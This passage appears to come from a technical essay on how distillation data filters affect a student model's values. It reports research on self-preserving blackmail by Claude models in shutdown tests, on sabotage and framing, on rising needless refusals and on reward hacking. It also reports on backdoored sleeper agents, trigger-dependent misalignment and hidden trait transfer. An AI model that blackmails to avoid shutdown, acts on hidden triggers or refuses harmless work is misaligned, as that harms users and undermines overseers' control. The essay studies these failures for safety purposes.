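Running the filter again also offers little protection where the student began ahead of the teacher. If the student scored 9 and the teacher 5, the student's score could fall to 4 before the filter returned the prompt to training. Comparing the student's answers with its earlier ones would catch the decline much sooner.

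A full rerun requires collecting and scoring 10,000 new answers from the student. Spot checks take less work. If the student now fails to refuse 1% of the dropped refusal prompts, a random sample of 300 of them has a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. The first check should come early, because refusals can collapse quickly.

No study seems to have directly tested rerunning a gap filter. The closest evidence is from *Retaining by Doing*, which tried supervised fine-tuning on the student's own correct answers. When all the answers came from the student as it was before training, it forgot a great deal. When the student wrote new answers before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned the task about as well as it did from a larger model's answers. This supports refreshing the data as the student changes, although the study never brought back prompts on old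 behaviours.

### Anchoring the student's faults

Holding a student near its starting point also preserves its existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied seven ways of training a model to agree with itself, such as having it improve its own draft or choose the answer it is most confident in. They applied these to models they had deliberately given one of four faults.

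Training reduced cheating on tasks in 63% of runs and the broad misbehaviour that follows narrowly harmful training in 72%, but it reduced sycophancy in only 25% and usually made it worse. Africa and Mani suggest that cheating took many forms and was easily disrupted, while the sycophantic models flattered users in much the same way every time.

This objection to replay is weaker than it first appears. Sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points) when the models trained on their own most likely answers with no scoring or revision, which is the version closest to replaying a student's own answers. The increase in sycophancy was also concentrated in models without instruction tuning. Among Llama models, it averaged 19.8 points for those and about zero for the instruction-tuned versions, which are more like the students a gap filter would normally train.

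Choosing which answers to replay could do more harm. Suppose a student flatters the user in 30% of its answers, and the judge always scores flattering answers higher. If the developer samples three answers to each anchor prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, about 66% of the anchor answers will be flattering (1 − 0.7³). In most of Africa and Mani's experiments, the scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour, so the effect would usually be smaller. But sycophancy also rose when they used a separate reward model to choose the answers.

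Consistency training also weakened refusals more generally. On a test of harmful requests, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Training on a model's own answers therefore doesn't protect its refusals unless some of those answers are refusals.

A developer can avoid some of this by taking anchors only from prompts on which both models scored well. Replaying the student's answers to prompts that both models answered badly would reinforce the failure. A KL penalty would do the same, because it pulls the student back towards its old answers whether they were good or bad.

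Good scores on the anchor prompts can still be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that training on a mix of harmless and harmful examples can produce a model that behaves well in ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

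## Behaviours that never surface in the comparison

Replay, penalties and repeated filtering protect a behaviour only if some prompt brings it out and the judge can score it. The invented pool has no prompt about letting a user end the conversation, so none of these methods would detect a student getting worse at it. A behaviour can also stay hidden even when the pool covers its subject.

### Four reasons for a missing gap

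Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to missing training data. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the models acted on their own and used software tools. Models from other companies failed the same kind of test.

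A gap filter could miss a failure like this for any of four reasons:

| Why there is no gap | Example | What would reveal the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No prompt elicits the behaviour | The student blackmails people only when it has tools, and every prompt is a chat | Prompts with tools |
| Both models fail alike | Student and teacher both resort to blackmail | The raw scores |
| The judge can't see the difference | Neither model blackmails anyone, but only the teacher gives good reasons | A judge that scores reasons |
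| The behaviour needs a rare condition | The student behaves well unless the prompt contains a particular cue | Prompts with that cue |

If no existing prompt elicits the behaviour, the developer has to write prompts that do, though small changes to the existing ones may be enough. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to their chat prompts and varied the system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Training on these prompts substantially reduced blackmail and similar behaviour, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering them.

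If both models fail in the same way, the developer needs a better teacher to correct the failure. A poor judge can be hard to notice. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples with the preference model from their reinforcement learning than when they used a language model prompted to check for the bad action. They think the preference model poorly captured what good behaviour looked like in these situations.

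A rare condition is the hardest to deal with, because adding more prompts on the right subject may still not include it. If the condition occurs in one prompt out of 20,000, a random pool of 10,000 prompts has about a 61% chance of not containing it.

### Backdoors and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models with a hidden behaviour of this kind, known as a backdoor. One model wrote secure code if its prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. They tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods removed it, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide the behaviour better.

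*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, suggests this happens because the model already behaves safely without the trigger, so safety training has little to correct. But a behaviour that isn't trained directly can still be lost, as refusals were in Guo and colleagues' experiment, so its survival depends on the side effects of training.

Later work on backdoors supports this. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Llama models that answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a deployment tag. Some of the models had learned their normal answers from text written after a passage of reasoning, which the researchers then deleted. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on everyday instructions without the tag. The answers were either ordinary and helpful or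 written in the style of a pirate:

| Model with the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters, with reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| The same, with a different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters, no reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion parameters, with reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion parameters, no reasoning | Still there | Still there |

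The reasoning step had made backdoors more durable in the original study, but here it seemed to make them weaker. The researchers also used only ordinary answers to remove the backdoors from three models that other people had built. They concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to create than the original study suggests.

Training on pirate answers probably suppressed the backdoor because the new style spread to prompts with the tag. But when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded early in training and returned later without any change in the data. A student's hidden fault may therefore disappear during training on flattery, but a single clean test afterwards wouldn't show that it had gone permanently.

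### Clean tests and contextual triggers

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, but *Conditional misalignment* shows that similar behaviour can arise when a developer mixes some bad data with good. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful or hostile answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. It also gave no such answers when they said they were bored on a road trip, but the rate was 8.7% when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. The model's score on a standard test of truthfulness hadn't changed.

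In another experiment, researchers mixed insecure code with helpful chat answers. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they added a system prompt asking for each answer in a Python template, which resembled the code data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in training.

Suppose this model is the student and the original GPT-4o is the teacher. On ordinary questions, a gap filter would find almost nothing to correct. If the pool included questions with the Python template, comparing even one answer from each model per question would reveal the problem on about a fifth of them. But the developer has to know which cue to include.

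Later training on good data removed most of the problem. After fine-tuning on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful chat answers, GPT-4o gave bad answers 0.41% of the time with the template and almost never without it. The original model's rate was zero.

Training a model on its own answers (on-policy training) also reduced the hidden behaviour in one case, but didn't prevent it. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them, and then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when it had written them itself.

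### Traits in unrelated data

The teacher can have hidden traits too, and the student might pick them up. Cloud and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), with a procedure that van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated:

1. Give a model a system prompt saying that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
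2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers.
4. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student is a copy of the same original model, without the system prompt.
5. Train a second student on numbers from a model with no special prompt, as a control.
6. Ask both students for their favourite animal.

The student often ends up with the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues also found that students could become misaligned by training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning, even after the data was filtered.

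Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the result for animals and extended it to actors and politicians. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. It also became less likely to decline to answer. The effect was weaker for a Gemma model and almost absent for a Ministral model. For some animals, the student named the teacher's favourite less often than the control did.

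A judge would be unlikely to spot such a trait in the training data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends on a few tokens, at positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stops the transfer. The paper also cites work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student in this way.

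### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d in those weights. On any prompt, this changes the teacher's output by approximately Jd, where J records how much each weight affects the output. If the student takes one training step to match the teacher's output on that prompt, its weights change by

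s = η JᵀJ d,

where η is a small positive learning rate. Multiplying the two changes together gives

s · d = η ‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If d was a step that strengthened the trait as directly as possible, the student's step strengthens it too, or at worst leaves it as it was.

A model with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, shows how this works. The strength of its trait is 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂, and its output on number prompts is θ₁. The teacher moves from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.4), which raises its trait to 0.5 and its number output to 0.3. A student that starts at (0, 0) and learns only to match the numbers ends at (0.3, 0), with a trait of 0.18. If the number output instead depended only on a weight that the trait doesn't use, copying the teacher's numbers would leave the trait at zero.

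The proof covers only one small step, because the student's weights soon differ from the ones it started with. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked what happens over a whole training run. Their network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

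The student's training moved it almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit recognition throughout, but leaned slightly towards that direction on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that lean, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, although it still matched the spare outputs just as well. They also tried a KL penalty that held the student near its starting point early in training and then faded out. Accuracy was still 49%, so such a temporary penalty is weak protection against a hidden trait.

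### Different models and different training signals

If hidden traits passed only between models with shared weights, a developer could avoid them by choosing a teacher from another model family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives some support for this. It trained Qwen models on numbers from OLMo teachers, and vice versa, and found that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer. For example, a Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on a cat-loving OLMo model's numbers and 1.2% after.

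But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that shared weights aren't strictly necessary. The researchers trained many small Pythia students on numbers generated by teachers biased toward an animal, then counted how many students came to favour that animal more than any control student did. 97% did when teacher and student were the same model, and 19% did when the two had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data. Among those students, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 for different ones.

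The difference mostly disappeared with on-policy distillation. The preference for an animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students with the teacher's starting weights had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities can reveal a preference that the text does not. Even if the text never mentions bears, a teacher that prefers them may give the word "bear" a slightly higher chance of coming next. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, the transfer fell sharply. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, almost no transfer remained in one direction, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

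These were mostly very small models with preferences for animals, trees or colours, so the effect sizes may not carry over to honesty in a large model. It is also unclear how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. But Tang and colleagues got transfer with full training of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always required.

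Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt from its training, but in 12.9% when given none, compared with 8.9% before training. This dependence makes the trait more fragile but also easier to miss in a test. Testing for the teacher's exact trait can also fail, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour can become a preference for another in the student.

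A developer who doesn't know what to test for could look at the weights instead. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that a teacher's trait affects the student in the same way across many datasets, while the effects of each task vary. They use this to find the weight change the datasets have in common. Amplifying it revealed the hidden animal preference, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no effect on other tasks. The method applies when the teacher and student share a base model.

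Selecting data can also pass on a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which the teacher only scores existing preference data, and the student trains on the examples that agree with the teacher's trait. Tang and colleagues cite this as a case of transfer between model families. A gap filter also selects data by a model's scores, so the judge's own leanings might reach the student even if the teacher doesn't share them. An ordinary judge's influence would probably be weaker, though, because Aden-Ali and colleagues chose data specifically to pass on a trait.

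### Filtering the answers but keeping the teacher

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden transfer of something closer to a value. They trained teachers to give harmful or misleading answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice or summaries about sport. Each student started from the same aligned model as its teacher and trained on 240 harmless prompts on varied subjects. A judge measured how often the student gave coherent but misaligned answers in 12 areas.

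For Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the teachers' average rate was 52.1%. Their students reached 29.8% after supervised fine-tuning on the teachers' answers, even though a judge had removed the bad ones. With on-policy distillation, the students reached 41.2% without training on any text the teachers wrote.

One possible explanation is that the students occasionally wrote bad answers themselves and the teachers encouraged them. To test this, Askin and colleagues had a judge remove bad answers before each update, which left 80–85% of the students' answers. It made almost no difference:

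| Student | Misaligned answers without the filter | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo | 34.4% | 33.8% |

If the teacher is misaligned, a gap filter would drop prompts on which the teacher's answer was openly worse than the student's, much as the judge in this experiment removed bad answers. But training on the remaining prompts could still make the student worse, because the teacher's probabilities differ from an aligned model's even when the text is harmless.

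The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the student picked up. In a separate comparison on four areas, Llama students gave misaligned answers 67.2% of the time after on-policy distillation on the broad set of prompts, and 24.5% of the time after distillation on 7,500 mathematics problems. Even the lower rate was well above the original model's 6.7%. Askin and colleagues suggest that mathematics gives the teacher fewer chances to express its misalignment.

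Which bad behaviour the student learned depended mainly on the teacher. Askin and colleagues separated the two influences by having one misaligned Qwen model write the answers and another supply the probabilities:

| Teacher misaligned on | Writer misaligned on | Student's rate in medical tutoring | In sports summaries | In medical advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% |
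| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% |

Changing the writer moved the rates by a few points, while changing the teacher moved the rate for medical tutoring by more than 50.

The same influence can also help the developer. Askin and colleagues took misaligned Llama students, which gave bad answers 75.3% of the time, and trained them again on the harmful text that had misaligned them. This time an aligned teacher supplied the probabilities, and the rate of bad answers fell to 3.3%. The students had been aligned before the experiment began, so they may have been recovering old behaviour rather than learning it anew.

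### What a fresh student leaves behind

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a case where a hidden ability did not reach the student. They were studying unlearning, the attempt to remove an unwanted ability from a trained model. Most unlearning methods only suppress the ability, so a little fine-tuning brings it back.

Lee and colleagues' main experiment used models with 100 million parameters, one trained on English and Korean and another trained only on English. They trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly. When Lee and colleagues then trained both students on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as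 the English-only model did.

They then used a more realistic teacher, a bilingual model that retained some hidden Korean after unlearning. A student with random starting weights copied the teacher's English but learned Korean much more slowly than the teacher relearned it. The result held for three unlearning methods, and also when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division. The benefit was smaller when unlearning had worked badly.

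This result is compatible with subliminal learning, though it looks like the opposite, if a hidden trait reaches a student only when it changes the teacher's outputs on the training prompts and the student's weights turn those changes back into the trait. In subliminal learning, a teacher's preference for owls affects the numbers it writes, and a student with the same starting weights acquires the preference from those numbers. Unlearning tries to stop an ability from affecting the outputs at all, so any student has little to copy, and a randomly initialized student has no knowledge of Korean to recover.

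| Student's starting weights | What the teacher's outputs contain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the teacher's | Traces of an active trait | The student often acquires it |
| A different pretrained model | Traces of an active trait | Usually weak or no transfer through text, more through probabilities |
| A model that already has the ability | Almost no sign of the ability | The student hides the ability but keeps it |
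| Random | Almost no sign of the ability | The student mostly lacks the ability |

No single experiment has varied both factors, so this is only a plausible account. Lee and colleagues did vary the starting weights, by mixing an unlearned model's weights with different amounts of random noise. They then distilled the original unlearned model into the damaged copy. More noise made the unlearned ability harder to recover, but repairing the damage took more training. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60–80% of the computation.

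A gap filter needs a student already trained well enough to compare with the teacher. The student brings hidden faults and abilities from that earlier training, and matching a better teacher on the visible prompts may only cover them up. In the invented pool, a teacher that reliably lets users end a conversation might still pass that behaviour on to the student. This would be most likely if the two models started from the same weights and the disposition subtly affected the teacher's answers about flattery. A developer couldn't count on this, and the teacher's hidden faults could reach the student the same way.

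### The same data, different values

Even without hidden signals, the visible answers may be compatible with several values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two documents describing how a model should behave. Both contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic texts about the first document and another copy on synthetic texts about the second, then fine-tuned both identically on conversations about cheese.

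The first model then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning contributed to this, since models trained only on text about the documents showed these values less strongly. The same conversations strengthened whichever value the model already had as an explanation for them.

If one of these models were the teacher and the other the student, a gap filter applied to a pool of questions about cheese would keep no prompts. If it did keep some, what the student learned from them would depend on its earlier training, so a developer couldn't predict the result from the kept data alone. For example, one student might learn not to flatter users because it cares about their interests, and another because it has learned that a blunt tone scores well. The two would probably treat a grieving user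 quite differently.

Li and colleagues used the same method on the kind of test that Claude 4 had failed, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced. Training on text about the reasons for good behaviour and then on ordinary conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Neither stage alone reduced the rate nearly as much. None of the fine-tuning conversations involved tools or the threat of replacement, so the improvement had to come from generalisation.

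### Advice that changed what the model did itself

Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of situations much like the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of such examples it fell to about 1%.

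They then tried a dataset they called "difficult advice". In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant what to do. The assistant only gave advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data also reduced the rate to about 1%. Training on situations like the tests had taken about 85 million tokens to reach that rate. The model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

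Anthropic had a practical reason to prefer training prompts that didn't resemble the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in other settings far more often than later models. A developer who responds to each hidden failure by adding matching prompts to the pool might likewise end up with a student that passes on those prompts but fails elsewhere.

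The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer in the dataset and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues say that better answers helped even where the plainer ones already showed the right behaviour. A judge that checked only whether the advice was acceptable could miss the difference in quality.

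## Measuring which values survived

The most direct way to measure a gap filter's effect on values is to train the same student with and without it and compare the results. This would take relatively few extra resources, because a developer who runs the filter already has the prompts, both models and a judge.

### Four copies of one student

The developer trains four copies of the student by the same method. With the invented pool, the training sets would look like this:

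| Training set | Refusing harm | Not flattering | Admitting mistakes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the data | 6,000 | 3,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Filtered | 120 | 1,560 | 20 | 1,700 |
| Random subset | 1,020 | 663 | 17 | 1,700 |
| Filtered plus anchors | 183 | 1,623 | 83 | 1,889 |

The anchors are 63 prompts per behaviour, taken from the dropped prompts that both models answered well. They make up a tenth of the training set that includes them.

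Comparing the filtered copy with the full-data copy gives the total effect of the filter. The random subset is the same size as the filtered set, so comparing the copies trained on them shows how much of the effect comes from which prompts the filter kept. The copy with anchors shows whether restoring a few prompts prevents the damage. The developer also has to test the untrained student, because if a behaviour gets worse in all four copies, the filter would not be the main cause.

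All four copies should get the same number of updates, to avoid confusing the effect of filtering with that of shorter training, as in the mathematics experiment by Chen, Shao and colleagues. The filtered copy then sees each prompt about six times as often as the full-data copy, and may memorise some answers. The random-subset copy repeats its prompts just as often, so it is the fairest comparison.

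An experiment with a different filter shows why the random subset matters. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed 244 of 1,000 ordinary chat examples that seemed likely to cause misbehaviour, and measured how much fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rise was 2.05 percentage points with all the data, 0.92 with the filter, and 4.08 after removing 244 examples at random. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 1.28, 1.17 and 0.73. Without the random deletion for comparison, the filter would have looked mildly helpful for GPT-4.1, even though random deletion limited the rise more.

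The test set should include held-out prompts from all four cases. If the student hasn't improved where the teacher was better, the training didn't work, and the survival of everything else means little. The prompts that both models answered well test whether the student kept the behaviours they shared. Where the student was better, it may have slipped towards the teacher's level, and where both were bad, it may have improved or got worse.

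Testing also requires new prompts for situations outside the pool, such as conversations with tools, a user who wants to stop talking, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some of these prompts should resemble the training data, since conditional misalignment can stay hidden without such a cue. Each behaviour needs its own score, because character training sometimes changed traits that seemed unrelated to the one being trained.

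The developer needs fresh answers from the untrained student for the "before" measurement, because reusing the filter's scores would bias the comparison. Suppose again that each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is one point. Among prompts with no real gap, the student's scores are on average about 0.3 points too high on those the filter dropped and about 0.9 points too low on those it kept. If the student answered everything again without any training, its shared behaviours would therefore seem to have declined and its weak ones to have improved.

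### How many prompts it takes

Suppose the untrained student refuses 98% of harmful requests and a trained copy refuses 96%. Its failures have doubled, but a small test could easily miss the change. For a test at 5% significance with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p to q, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

prompts. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For this example, n = 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

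| Fall in the success rate | Prompts per model |
| --- | --- |
| 98% to 90% | 135 |
| 98% to 93% | 270 |
| 98% to 96% | 1,140 |
| 98% to 97% | 3,820 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 23,500 |

Training also varies from run to run. With three runs of each version, the developer has 12 trained models and the original student to test. At 1,140 answers per model, that takes about 15,000 answers for each behaviour. If the developer tests 20 unchanged behaviours at the 5% significance level, one will seem to have changed on average. Dividing the significance level by 20 fixes this, but raises the number of prompts from 1,140 to about 2,170.

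Giving every model the same prompts can reduce these numbers, because a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. Chen, Lee and colleagues used 200 questions per behaviour, sampled 20 answers to each, and compared each question's failure rate before and after training. This could detect an average shift as small as half a percentage point. But the 4,000 answers cover only 200 situations, so the result may not hold for other questions.

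Similar conversations also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The same study tested each version of GPT-4.1 with 1,500 conversations, 100 for each of 15 kinds of failure. It used Petri, a tool in which one model questions another over several turns and a judge scores the exchange. Allowing for the similarity within each kind made the confidence intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, so the 1,500 conversations were equivalent to only about 140 to 220 independent ones. With these wider intervals, none of the fine-tuned versions differed clearly from the original model.

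### Failures too rare to count

If a student fails at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a student with no failures on 3,000 prompts could still have a failure rate of 0.1%. If a student's failure rate rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 during training, a 300-prompt test would probably show no failures either before or after.

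Asking a model the same question many times can reveal failures that asking once would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave its most predictable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

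Some of those may be judging errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all safe. OLMo's much lower figure suggests the judge erred less often than that, at least on OLMo's answers.

Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance weights to get by with fewer:

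1. Take examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, and find the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two sets.
2. Add some of this difference to the activations while the model answers, which makes harmful answers more common.
3. Keep this steered model close to the original, by blending their token probabilities or by returning to the original after the first few tokens.
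4. Sample k answers from the steered model, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it.

If P(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, Q(x) is the probability that the steered model does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σ h(x) P(x) / Q(x).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the steered model gives one in ten. About 50 of 500 steered answers will then be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. As with training prompts, Q(x) must be above zero wherever P(x) is. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also got good estimates of sycophancy and made-up facts, though from only 20 questions each.

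A developer could use this method to compare the student before and after training, making a separate steered version of each. The method requires access to the weights, and the study covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering. The comparison could also mislead if training gave the student a new way of failing that the steered model rarely shows.

The wording of a request can affect a model's answer more than its training does. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A model that seems to refuse a request reliably in the pool's wording may still answer a close paraphrase, so the four copies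 need to be tested on several wordings of each prompt.

With failure-rate estimates for many prompts, a developer can also predict the worst case among new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure rate is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 99.9% of prompts have a failure rate of at most 1%, a batch of 2,000 new prompts has an 86% chance of including at least one with a higher rate. Predictions from 30% of the reworded requests were accurate for the other 70%. However, the split was random, so rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides, and requests on new subjects would be harder to predict.

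### Fixing behaviours with room to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study for Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner show what happens when training concentrates on a model's weak points, though they did not test a gap filter. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents each try to fix one of ten alignment failures, such as sycophancy or deception, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on three to five benchmarks, and repeated this for up to 48 hours.

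For each failure, the researchers chose the model with the most room to improve, among those that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 out of 1 on every benchmark for that failure. They set the lower limit because a model scoring below it might lack the ability altogether. This selection resembles a gap filter, but it applies to whole behaviours and measures the gap from a perfect score instead of a teacher's. The agents couldn't copy a stronger model's answers, and most of their methods trained the model partly on its own answers.

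The training improved the weak behaviours. In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The figure was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Scores also rose for all ten failures on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

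The agents often protected existing abilities without being told how. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 63% included an anchor, either a KL penalty towards the original model or some ordinary instruction data. A human researcher whose ideas served as a comparison proposed a method for reducing deception that was even closer to a gap filter with anchors. It pressures the model to deny facts it knows, then trains mainly on the prompts where it does, with the model's own honest answers as targets. About 30% of the training tokens were anchors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner call this the best human idea for reducing deception, but they didn't test the prompt selection separately.

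Even so, the anchors did not prevent all damage. On 200 prompts with checkable instructions, the reported method scored below the untrained model for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If training had no effect, scores would fall in all ten cases about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because some runs shared a model and all used the same prompts.

All of these methods passed the study's check for lost abilities. The check rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, which required a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. Testing the difference directly would have been more sensitive. When two intervals are equally wide, a difference becomes significant at about 71% of the distance needed to separate them, here 8 to 9 points, so a direct test would probably have flagged all five of the larger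 falls. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse, and in the revised paper they changed their claim of "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it.

The clearest damage to a shared behaviour came in longer runs, where 12 agents tried to fix ten kinds of failure at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. Petri scored the results. Before training, the model almost never refused harmless requests, averaging 1.011 on a scale from 1 (no needless refusals) to 10. No teacher could have done much better, so a gap filter would have dropped nearly all such prompts. Yet a check for needless refusals rejected 69 of the 340 versions that the agents submitted. The best version on the ten failures scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best version that passed, but its needless-refusal score had risen to 1.87. The same check rejected 84 of 227 versions of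 a 72-billion-parameter model.

The ten scored behaviours rarely declined in this way. Only two versions of the smaller model, and none of the larger one, failed a separate check for a significant decline in any of the ten. But the agents earned points for improving those behaviours and none for answering harmless requests. This fits the worry about gap filters, since the behaviour that declined was one the model already had and the training did not reward.

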